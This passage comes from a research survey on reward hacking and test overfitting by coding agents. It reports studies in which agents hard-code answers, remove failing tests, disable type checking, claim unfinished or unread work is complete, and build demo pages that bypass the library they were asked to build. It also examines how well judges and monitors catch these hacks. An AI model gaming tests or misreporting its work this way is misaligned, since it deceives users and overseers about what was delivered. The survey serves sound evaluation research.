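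Experts can also disagree with the developers about what a design reveals. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) argues that several design choices suggest optimisation for passing tests rather than building general abstractions. For instance, the optimiser re-reads assembly text, whereas compilers normally use an internal representation of the program. Lattner built the C compiler Clang, so this judgement is well informed. But an agent that couldn't build a better architecture might have produced the same design.

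### Judges and hidden tests as detectors

Few people can read thousands of programs this closely, so researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems, along with test files the agents could read and edit. The researchers withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agents. A language model then used the problem and the submitted code to classify each submission as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. People reviewed the submissions that any of the automated methods flagged.

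On the 145 problems with sound tests, only nine submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts, two had hard-coded answers, and three were heuristics, which handle many of the tests without solving the general problem. Each honest attempt failed just one held-out test, because it was too slow for a large test or missed an edge case. Three other heuristics passed every test, so the held-out tests didn't catch all the programs that failed to solve the general problem.

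The judge did better when GPT-5 filled the role, with one false positive on these problems and no known case missed. Held-out tests added little to what it found. But the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and some hacks may have gone unnoticed because people did not review most unflagged submissions. Contest programs are also much shorter than a database or a compiler.

A judge can correctly label a program a heuristic without identifying why the agent wrote it. One heuristic that Claude Code wrote tries every possibility for inputs up to 3 and prints 0 for anything larger. A comment in the code explains that larger inputs are "computationally infeasible with brute force" and that most tests of them probably expect 0. Claude had no efficient algorithm, which is implementation difficulty, and it expected the tests to accept a guess, which is weak optimisation signal. A developer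 can't tell from the label which of these problems to fix.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that ordinary bugs can look like hacks. Its testbed has about 750 coding problems, each with an exploitable checker and a secure one. The difference between the two scores is meant to measure reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed. A small model, Qwen 3 4B, did well on the exploit type called "inadequate test coverage" largely because its honest attempts missed edge cases. A less able model can therefore look more inclined to hack by this measure. EleutherAI says newer versions of its dataset have fewer of these spurious cases.

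Later evaluations of judges are less encouraging than EvilGenie. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding samples. The judges caught between 67% and 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 11.1% of the other samples. Those false alarms matter when hacks are rare. The judge with the highest catch rate wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other samples. If 20 of 1,000 programs were hacks, it would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 46 other programs, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong.

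Judges can also overfit to the cases used to tune them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small tuning set but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Kezendirane also found that a monitor can miss unfamiliar exploits. The most capable of three monitors, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of 14 attempts at the known manipulations and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then gave Gemini 25 episodes in which the agent padded its report with extra orders it could complete, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but never flagged it, even when the instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

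### What the agent's reasoning adds

A transcript can record what an agent knew as well as what it did. Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce. Somewhat more than half the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. One behaviour the model looked for was overselling, where an agent's messages make its work seem more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

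In one session, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its report it marked the integration tests as converted, with a tick, and didn't mention the removal. The agent knew the work was incomplete, but its note doesn't show whether it could have converted the removed test with more effort.

Another session gives better evidence of the cause. In its reasoning, the agent considered two ways to handle type errors in a set of test files, switching off type checking or fixing all the errors. It switched off type checking to "quickly resolve the problem". The agent treated fixing the errors as an option and chose the quicker one, which suggests that ability wasn't the obstacle. But it never attempted the fix, so we have only its own assumption that it could have fixed them.

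The 1.8% does not estimate how often agents leave work undone. The judging instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* exclude honest mistakes from the severe category, and the team decided not to measure laziness because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected something. That omission matters here because we would need to distinguish neglect from inability.

An agent's open statement that it is taking a shortcut is good evidence that it did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent that had access to stored evaluation results wrote in its reasoning that it was using the expected answer. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcut, because a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its decision.

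### What the final report adds

Inaccurate reports are far more common than severe overselling. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This is much higher than Zhang's 1.8%, probably mainly because Yang and colleagues counted any such claim, however minor or innocent.

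An inaccurate report doesn't show that the agent knew it was inaccurate. In one case, a user's database had missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the new code skipped any block of SQL that began with a comment, and every block did, so no tables were created. The agent found the fault only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and challenged the claim. It could evidently diagnose the problem once it was told there was one, so missing feedback seems to explain the initial failure better than inability does.

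OverclaimBench tests how agents report on tasks they should be able to finish. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. All the files in a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unopened or unseen. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap.

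Inability is unlikely to explain why agents leave relevant files unread, since opening a file is one of the easiest things a coding agent does. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and found that agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Together with the total number of missed defects, these rates imply that in roughly four out of five misses, the agent had not read all the evidence. The defects that agents happened to read may have been easier to spot, but most misses still seem to result from agents not reading all the relevant lines.

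A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues gave six models the same tasks and either required or prohibited delegation to subagents (further copies of an agent that handle part of the work). Requiring delegation increased the share of complete reviews in both the Claude and GPT families, so the original shortfall was not a fixed limit of the models. But subagents also add working capacity, so instructions and effort alone don't explain the improvement. Honesty did not improve with coverage, and when reviews were still incomplete despite required delegation, between 83% and 100% of each model's reports did not disclose the gap.

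Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders in training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, or that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they claimed and never learned the difference between doing it and only claiming to. Either way, the missing signal would lie in training, but they tested neither idea. They also shaped the tasks to stress thorough review, because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. When an agent builds a database or a compiler, the step it leaves out may be much harder than opening a file.

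## Adding visible tests and watching the gap

An agent's code and transcripts only sometimes show whether it could have built the behaviour it left out. A more direct check is to start testing for that behaviour and see whether the same agent then builds it. Zhao and colleagues tried this in SpecBench by adding composition tests to the visible suites.

### Three visible suites and one held-out suite

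The experiment compares three versions of the visible suite. The first is the ordinary suite, in which each test exercises a single feature. The second adds composition tests, which need several features to work together. The third adds composition tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The held-out suite stays the same throughout, so if the held-out score changes, the programs must have changed.

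When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. They explain that the new tests guided the agent towards fixing interactions "it previously had no incentive to address". On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, which they attribute to the larger test set placing "conflicting demands on tightly coupled code". On several other tasks, the gap barely moved however many tests the agent could see, and they suggest that those compositions are too hard to implement. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, but can backfire when the compositions are hard.

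If that reading is right, adding tests is a simple way to sort tasks by cause. But it relies on numbers the paper doesn't give. For this experiment, Zhao and colleagues report only the gap between the visible and held-out scores, not the scores themselves. The whole study comprised about 2,000 runs, but they don't say how many each bar in the chart represents. They also don't name the agent or the search loop used in this experiment.

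### How the SQL gap could shrink without better code

Without the separate scores, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from harder visible tests, which lower the visible score even if the program stays exactly the same. To see how large this effect could be, suppose a program passes a share V of its *n* visible tests and a share H of the held-out tests. Someone then adds *m* composition tests that are as hard as the held-out ones, so the program passes a share H of those too. Its score on the enlarged visible suite is

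V* = (*n*V + *m*H) / (*n* + *m*)

and its new gap is

V* − H = (V − H) × *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Doubling the visible suite in this way halves the gap. The SQL database has 15 visible tests, so adding 15 composition tests would cut a 35-point gap to 17.5 points, and adding 43 would cut it to 9. We don't know how many tests were added.

The table shows three ways the gap could fall to 9 points, assuming the database started with a visible score of 100% and a held-out score of 65%.

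| | Visible score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the added tests | 100% | 65% | 35 |
| The agent fixes most compositions | 100% | 91% | 9 |
| The agent fixes some of them | 87% | 78% | 9 |
| The program doesn't change | 74% | 65% | 9 |

The first of the three seems most likely. Agents in SpecBench bring the visible score close to 100% in most settings, and if they did the same on the enlarged suite, nearly all of the fall in the gap is recovery. This is an inference from other experiments, because the visible score on the enlarged suite, which would have settled the question, was not published.

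The result is also fragile because the held-out suite has only 11 queries, so a change of 26 points is about three queries. The SQL database described at the start had a gap of 65 points with the ordinary visible suite, while the gap in this experiment was 35 points with the same suite. That 30-point difference is larger than the fall that the added tests are supposed to explain. The two results may come from different agents, or the 35 may be an average over several runs. If the 35 and the 9 each came from a single run, chance could account for much of the difference between them.

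### Why the C compiler's gap might grow

Adding hard tests to the visible suite by itself lowers the gap, so something else must have caused the C compiler's 25-point rise. Either the held-out score fell or the visible score rose. If the agent was already passing nearly all the visible tests, the held-out score must have fallen by about 25 points or more, which would mean the extra tests did real harm. But the visible score may have had plenty of room to rise, because agents don't always pass nearly all of this task's visible tests. The genuine compiler that Codex wrote before its lookup table passed only 53% of them.

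The "conflicting demands" must arise in the agent's code, where a change that satisfies one test breaks another. SpecBench's own tests can't contradict each other, because the reference compiler passes all of them, visible and held-out. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they also ran the compiler on the added tests. It presumably passes those too, since the added tests check combinations that the specification already requires.

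This can happen in many places in C. The line `a * b;` multiplies two numbers if `a` is a variable, but it declares a pointer if an earlier line made `a` the name of a type. A compiler that handles expressions and declarations separately will get one of these wrong, and a quick fix for one can easily break the other. The conflict disappears if both parts of the compiler use a single table of type names, so it arises only under a poor design. The experiment was meant to test whether the agent could have found the better design.

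The search loop is another possible explanation. A lookup table can store the expected output of any visible test, however hard, so composition tests don't lower its score, though they do lower the score of a genuine but imperfect compiler. Suppose a genuine compiler passes 98% of the ordinary visible tests and 83% of the held-out tests, while a lookup table passes 97% and 0%. The loop keeps the genuine compiler, and the gap is 15 points. If composition tests reduce the genuine compiler's visible score to 90%, the loop keeps the lookup table and the gap grows to 97 points, even though the agent wrote the same two programs. The paper doesn't report which kinds of program the loop kept in this experiment, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

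Chance is a simpler explanation. In the AIDE search loop, gaps on the C compiler ranged from 0 to 99 points with the ordinary suite. If the standard deviation between runs is about 30 points, which seems plausible for such a range, each version of the suite would need about 12 runs for a 25-point difference to be twice its standard error. With one or two runs per version, a 25-point rise could easily occur by chance.

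### What an unmoved gap could mean

SpecBench defines the gap using the visible suite that the agent works against, which in this experiment includes the added tests. An agent that can't build the compositions will fail the added tests along with the held-out ones, so its visible score will drop towards its held-out score. Difficulty therefore predicts a smaller gap. It would fit the tasks where the gap barely moved if the visible score covered only the original tests, which the agent can pass without being able to build the compositions.

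If the gap stays the same, the added tests may have been too few to affect the score, or so easy that the agent's program already passed them. The agent may also have fixed its code to pass them and still done no better on the held-out suite. In that case, the agent can evidently make some features work together, but the added tests missed the combinations it fails on.

Added tests can easily miss combinations of features. Ten features form 120 groups of three, so 30 added tests that each use a different group leave 90 groups untested. An agent that writes a special case for each visible combination will pass all 30 tests and gain nothing on the other 90. Some held-out tests may not involve combinations at all. About a fifth of the C compiler's held-out tests (61 of 299) are invalid programs that it should reject. A compiler that accepts them all can't score more than 80%, however well it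 combines features, and tests of valid combinations give the agent no reason to fix this.

The agent's score on the added tests would help distinguish missing signal from implementation difficulty. If the agent fails both the added tests and the held-out ones, difficulty is a reasonable explanation, although the agent may also have run out of time or made poor use of the test results. If it passes the added tests but fails the held-out ones, signal is probably still missing for the behaviour that matters.

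### What else a new test changes

Even if the held-out score clearly rises, the cause may be the information in the new tests rather than the incentive to pass them, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

More tests also take up more of the agent's time. Each step in SpecBench has a time limit, and a larger suite takes longer to run and produces more failures to investigate. An agent that spends its steps on five new failures may leave older faults unfixed, or break working code and have no time to repair it. The held-out score could then fall even though the agent could have built everything with more time.

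The added tests can also raise the held-out score just by changing which drafts the search loop keeps. If one of several SQL drafts happens to have a shared record of columns, composition tests can lead the loop to select it, even though the agent wrote nothing different. A higher score would still support the missing-signal explanation, since the agent had already shown it could do the work, but it would reveal little about how the agent responds to feedback. Researchers could check for this with little extra work by saving every draft from the ordinary runs and scoring the drafts on the composition tests afterwards.

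The number of added tests might also matter. Any extra tests could catch ordinary bugs or keep the agent working longer, whether or not they combine features. Placebo tests, which enlarge the suite without testing new behaviour, would control for part of this, but the SpecBench experiment did not include them.

### A precedent in automatic program repair

Researchers ran similar experiments a decade earlier on automatic program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, tries many small changes, and accepts a change (a patch) if the program then passes every test. One well-known tool, GenProg, deletes lines of code or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, and builds on the edits that help the program pass the most tests. It doesn't read a specification, so the tests are its only guide to what the program should do.

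*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) scored patches from GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, on tests that the tools had never seen. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment, and the program KLEE generated most of the second by analysing a correct solution. The researchers gave the tools the instructor's tests and kept the second suite for scoring.

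The tools were designed to accept only patches that passed every test they were given. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the withheld tests, a gap of 25 points.

Smith and colleagues then varied the amount of signal by giving the tools a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's tests for each of 778 faulty programs. They made 20 attempts at each level, or 62,240 attempts per tool. Patches built with fuller suites passed more of the withheld tests. This is much better evidence than a change in a single bar on a chart, because the tests were chosen at random and the researchers reported the withheld score directly. But the effect wasn't large, and even high-coverage suites left a gap. The comparison also includes only attempts that produced a patch. If fuller suites stopped the tools from finding patches for the harder bugs, the remaining patches would look better partly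 because they fixed easier bugs.

The kind of test mattered too. When the researchers swapped the suites and gave the tools the generated tests, the patches did much worse on the withheld ones. One of the six exercises was to return the median of three numbers, and one student's program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch for it returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The patch passes all six generated tests, but it gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

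With the same tests and a different random seed, GenProg also found a sound patch, which returns the third number only when neither of the others is the median. The tool could therefore produce a good repair, but nothing in the tests favoured it, so this is a clear case of missing signal.

The students' own fixes also failed some of the withheld tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' fixes. The students could read the assignment but saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. So a gap can appear even when the programmer has a specification and can't copy answers from the tests. However, these students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, and experienced programmers might do better.

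### Stronger tests and no patches

Smith and colleagues showed that better tests can lead to better patches, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes a case where they didn't. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real programs such as the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Qi and colleagues checked the patches and found correct ones for only 2 defects.

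Part of the problem was that 73 of libtiff's 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. Once the researchers compared outputs properly, only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches passed their tests, and 104 of those 110 simply removed functionality. In one libtiff defect, a check against integer overflow wrongly rejected valid input. A test covered that mistake, but no test covered the overflow itself. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code.

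Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, wrote a new test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these, GenProg produced no patches.

The stronger tests worked well as a filter, but they didn't lead GenProg to produce any more correct repairs. If we had tracked only the gap, this would have looked like a success, because once GenProg stopped producing patches, it had none that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

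Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that GenProg's search space, the set of patches it can construct, contained no correct patch for these defects. A newer tool called SPR could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. That is a clear example of implementation difficulty, since no test can lead a tool to a patch it can't construct.

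The second explanation is that the search had no gradient to follow. For most defects only one test failed at the start, so GenProg could improve its score only by passing that test, and a patch halfway to a correct repair scored no better than one that did nothing. This is a different kind of missing signal, because the behaviour was tested but partial progress earned no credit. The same could apply to composition tests in SpecBench. A query that needs four features either passes or fails, so an agent that gets three of them to work together scores the same as one that gets only two.

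### Counting the correct patches

A repair tool draws its patches from a defined set, so researchers can check whether that set contains a correct one. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, did this for SPR and a related tool, Prophet. They used 69 of the same 105 defects, leaving out 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes to the programs. For each defect, they examined 16 search spaces of different sizes.

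For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For most of the others, there was at most one. Wrong patches that passed all the tests typically outnumbered the correct ones by hundreds to one or even a thousand to one.

The PHP interpreter was the exception, with only tens of passing patches for each correct one. For three of its defects, every patch that passed was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the study. That inference is reasonable, although PHP also differs from the other programs in other ways.

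They also enlarged the search spaces without changing the tests, which amounts to giving a tool more ability but no more signal. The table adds up their results for Prophet on the defects for which its search space contained a correct patch. Prophet had 12 hours to work on each defect.

| | Standard search space | Largest search space |
|---|---|---|
| Search space contains a correct patch | 19 | 24 |
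| Prophet finds a correct patch first | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passes the tests first | 4 | 11 |
| Time runs out | 0 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet found fewer correct patches when searching it. This suggests that a more capable tool does not always leave a smaller gap. If the tests are weak, a tool that can write more programs can also write more wrong programs that pass.

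These counts come close to separating missing signal from difficulty, as researchers would like to do for coding agents. Prophet's largest search space contained no correct patch for 45 of the 69 defects. Of the other 24, Prophet repaired 6, failed on 11 because the tests accepted a wrong patch, and ran out of time on 7. Better tests alone would have recovered at most those 11. A stronger suite would have rejected the wrong patches, but Prophet might then have run out of time before reaching a correct one.

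### From repair tools to language models

Language models are much better than GenProg at proposing sensible code, so the ratios from 2016 don't apply to them. Prophet's results hint that learning from human code helps. Prophet searches the same patches as SPR and uses the same tests, but it ranks candidates using patterns learned from human patches. In the standard search space, the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 defects with Prophet and 11 with SPR. A language model has learned from far more human code, so a much larger share of its programs that pass the tests should be correct.

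But the basic problem remains. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of the older tools and modern coding agents. They point out that when a language model writes many candidate patches, the selector has more chances to find a valid fix, but also to accept a patch that exploits an incomplete test suite. They also conclude that extra tests can expose missed faults but reduce the number of correct repairs under a fixed budget, which is one possible explanation for what happened with the C compiler.

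Language models write the same kind of narrow patch. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch Claude wrote for a bug in copying a data series. The patch passes the developers' tests by adding a special case for an empty series, but copying still doesn't work as intended. Patches of this kind made up 16% of the faulty repairs in the study.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) applies Smith and colleagues' basic design to language models. For each of 449 reported problems in real Python projects, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the problem's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model's own test, and 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o the share was 33%.

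Ahmed and colleagues then let the model revise patches that had failed its test. For Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests, almost three times the rate for patches that passed at the first attempt. Revising code until it passes a test could well produce narrower fixes. But these problems were probably also harder, since the first attempt had failed, and either explanation could account for the higher rate. A model's test can also be wrong, and the study did not separate faulty tests from faulty patches.

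One part of the study does help separate the information in a test from the pressure to pass it. In some runs the model could see the test and more details about the failure, while in others it was told only that the test still failed.

| | Revised patches that pass the visible test | Of these, pass the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with test and details | 22 | 8 |
| Claude, without either | 14 | 6 |
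| GPT-4o, with test and details | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, without either | 16 | 5 |

Seeing the test helped both models pass it, but had less effect on the number of patches that really worked, especially for Claude. The numbers are too small to support much more than that, but they suggest that the rise in the visible score after adding tests can poorly predict the rise in the held-out score, and that researchers therefore need to report both.

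It isn't safe to compare such rates across studies, because they are calculated differently. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that 4% to 5% of patches from Agentless, the repair system that Ahmed and colleagues also used, pass the system's own test and fail the real tests. That figure is a share of all the tasks for which the system produced a patch, while Ahmed and colleagues report a share of the patches that passed. Dividing Claude's 50 failures by all 449 problems instead gives 11%. The 2025 study also finds fewer spurious patches on tasks with more tests of the reported fault, which fits the missing-signal explanation. But nobody varied the number of tests, and tasks with many tests may differ in other ways.

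The biggest difference between repair tools and language-model agents is that an agent's search space isn't fixed. Long and Rinard could print every patch template available to Prophet and look for a correct one, but nobody can list the programs that Claude or Codex might write. Adding a test also changes what an agent writes, whereas in GenProg and Prophet it mostly changes which candidates survive. We therefore can't show that a behaviour is beyond an agent by inspecting its options. We have to estimate the agent's chance of success from repeated runs, because a single run provides very little evidence. Even twenty failures in a row, with the behaviour fully tested and rewarded, would be consistent with a 14% chance of success on each run (at 95% confidence).

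## Giving the agent results from the real grader

Composition tests that a researcher adds may miss the combinations that an agent gets wrong. To get around this, the researcher can run the held-out tests while the agent is still working and give it the results. This oracle feedback shows the agent which of the scoring tests it currently fails, though it usually can't read their code.

Suppose the agent building the SQL database learns that its database fails a hidden query that groups by a column from a joined table. If the agent then fixes the failure with the same model and tools, it had the ability but lacked the signal. If the query still fails, implementation difficulty is a possible cause. A fix is more informative than a continued failure, which can have other causes, such as a faulty test or poor use of the results. But an agent that receives feedback usually also gets more time,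 and the extra time may explain the fix.

### Oracle feedback on real bug reports

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares oracle feedback against having no tests and against tests written by a language model. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where an agent changes a real project's code in response to a bug report or feature request. Two kinds of hidden test decide whether the change counts as a solution. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has done what was asked, while pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works.

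In every condition, the agent first writes a patch without feedback, and the score of that patch is the no-test result. In the other conditions, a separate program runs a fixed test on the patch and returns the output. The agent gets up to five rounds of revision, each of up to 40 turns, and can neither read nor change the test. The program submits the patch as soon as the test passes. In the generated-test condition, another agent writes the test from the report and the original code, without seeing the patch. In the oracle condition, the results come from the official fail-to-pass tests.

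The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. In the middle column, the same model wrote both the patches and the tests.

| | No tests | Generated tests | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Oracle feedback recovered 8.2 of the 18.5 points that GPT-5.6 missed on Verified (44%) and 11.8 of the 38.4 it missed on Pro (31%). Qwen, the weaker model, recovered 8.2 of 38.8 points (21%). Missing signal therefore explains a good share of the failures in all three cases, but most remained after feedback. Qwen's smaller recovery fits the explanation that implementation was too difficult, although Qwen may also be worse at using test output.

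A model could work out everything in the generated tests from the report and the code. On Verified, the tests still gave GPT-5.6 about half of the oracle's gain. For those tasks, the model apparently had enough information and skill, and lacked only a check. Some of the gain could also come from the extra work, since the agent that writes the test gives the problem a second reading.

On Pro, the generated tests produced almost none of the oracle's gain. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little there, since it targets a single behaviour and the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in Verified. That is plausible, but the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in Pro could produce the same pattern. A model can't write a test for a requirement missing from the prompt, but it can often learn the requirement from the output of a failed test. An agent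 working on the date widget task from SWE-bench Verified, for instance, would probably see that the test expected "0-0-0". Some of the 11.8 points may therefore come from filling in missing requirements.

Feedback can also show an agent that it has edited the wrong code. In one run, a further-trained version of Qwen had to fix a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool that garbled the parameter type `dict(str, str)` by splitting it at the comma. The agent first edited an unrelated parser. The output of a generated test showed that the text was still garbled, and within two rounds the agent found the right parser and fixed it. The agent understood the requirement and could write the fix, but it hadn't known that its first patch missed the fault.

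The study has no condition with five more rounds but no test results, so the extra rounds alone may account for part of the gains. Qwen scored lower with its own tests, which suggests that more rounds don't help by themselves, but those rounds came with misleading feedback, so they are a poor control.

### How wrong tests can look like inability

The agent solved 61.2% of tasks without tests and 57.3% when it had Qwen's tests and more time. The fault lay in Qwen's tests, since the same agent solved 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 and 69.4% with oracle feedback. A researcher who had run only the first two conditions could easily have concluded that the remaining tasks were too hard for the agent, much as Zhao and colleagues did for the SpecBench tasks where added tests barely changed the gap.

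Tao and colleagues counted a generated test as valid if it failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. Qwen produced valid tests for 22.2% of tasks and GPT-5.6 for 87.8%. In the experiment itself, a test only had to fail on the original code, because nobody has the reference fix in ordinary use. A test written for the wrong behaviour can easily meet that condition.

A wrong test can reject a correct patch, which the agent may then change to satisfy the test. It can also accept a wrong patch, so the agent stops too soon. The no-test score is the score of the first patch, so Qwen's drop suggests that revision broke more patches than it fixed.

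Having a separate agent write the test reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Tao and colleagues give the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks the empty list will fix the ordinary case, write a test for that case, and see the test pass. A second copy of the same model could easily overlook it too. So researchers should at least run their added tests on a program they know to be correct before blaming implementation difficulty.

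### Why oracle feedback is not an upper bound

Tao and colleagues say that the oracle score is "not a theoretical upper bound", so an agent with perfect signal might score higher. They don't explain why, but several features of their experiment could hold the score down.

The feedback covers only the fail-to-pass tests, while the final score also depends on the pass-to-pass tests. If the agent fixes the reported bug but breaks something else, the fail-to-pass tests still pass and the program immediately submits the faulty patch. The agent sees the test output but not the test code, so it may have to guess what a test does. If no patch passes within five rounds, the program submits the latest one, even if an earlier one was better.

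Results also depend on how well the agent uses feedback. With the same kind of oracle feedback, the trained version of Qwen reached 77.6%, 8.2 points more than the original, though part of that difference comes from better first patches. The 10.3% of Verified tasks that GPT-5.6 still failed with oracle feedback is therefore an upper limit on what difficulty explains in that setup, and delivering the feedback better might lower it.

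### Near-perfect scores and unused libraries

An oracle score can also be too high. Ma and colleagues give the clearest example among the studies covered here. Their agents had to rebuild a table component as a reusable library in the Angular framework. The original uses a different framework, React, and belongs to Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface parts. The agents had its full source code, so no requirement was missing from their instructions.

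Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. In one condition, the agent had no access to the 222 hidden tests. In another, it could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but its instructions called them "a development aid, not … the goal". In the third, the instructions dropped this warning and had the agent fix whatever failed and rerun the tests. All three sets of instructions asked for reusable building blocks instead of a single demonstration.

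In most runs with oracle access, the agent itself built the demonstration page that the tests ran against. Such a page can get its behaviour from the library or implement it separately, and the tests can pass either way. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code for four functions that have to maintain state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table gives each run's test score, then how many of these functions the page did not take from the library.

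| | No oracle | Oracle with warning | Oracle without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, run 1 | 177, 0 | 222, 0 | 222, 0 |
| Claude, run 2 | 165, 0 | 222, 0 | 222, 1 |
| Claude, run 3 | 189, 0 | 222, 0 | 222, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, run 1 | 148, 0 | 221, 3 | 222, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, run 2 | 166, 0 | 222, 3 | 221, 4 |
| GPT-5.5, run 3 | 173, 0 | 161, 0 | 221, 3 |

Without the oracle, the agents left 33 to 74 tested behaviours missing or broken. Every run ended because the agent decided it had finished, not because it had run out of time. Claude stopped after 17 to 27 minutes without the oracle, but with it worked for 65 to 221 minutes and ran the tests at least 35 times. In its best run without the oracle, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because its unit tests covered the logic.

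For Claude, this is strong evidence of missing signal. In four runs it scored 222 with all four audited functions supplied by the library, so it could implement the missing behaviours in the form the task required. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker because, although it could make the behaviours work on a page, none of its high-scoring runs took all four functions from the library. We don't know whether it could have built a library that passed as many tests.

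In the 11 runs where agents used the oracle, the audit found that 20 of the 44 functions were detached. The library contained working implementations of 12 of these that the page never called, and had no working implementation of the other 8. One GPT-5.5 run produced only a 1,758-line file and no library, but the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features it had implemented.

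Ma and colleagues checked the audit with a no-op ablation, which replaces a piece of code with a version that does nothing. They ablated each of the 12 unused implementations and reran the relevant tests, and no score changed. The ablation can detect when a library is in use, because tests failed when they applied it to three functions that the page did take from a library. In one of Claude's runs, the number of resizing tests that passed fell from 29 to 17, and the other two functions also failed some of their tests.

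The run that scored 161 is the exception among those with access. GPT-5.5 opened the help text for the testing tool, never ran the tests, and stopped after about nine minutes. It delivered a real library, and its score falls within the range of the runs without access. This suggests that using the results, not just having access to them, changed the agents' work. But this is only one run, and GPT-5.5 chose not to use the tests, so the comparison isn't controlled.

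Agents with oracle access also received extra information. They got example pages from the original component, and some test names included exact values, such as a cell height of 34 pixels. The scores without the oracle are slightly uncertain because those agents delivered no suitable page, so the researchers built one for each library. They estimate that this could shift a score by up to eight tests, which is far too little to explain the difference.

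Ma and colleagues don't call the result reward hacking, because every test checks behaviour that the task requires. It does count under the definition used here, since the agents scored well on the tests but failed to deliver the library.

### Keeping a measure that the agent never sees

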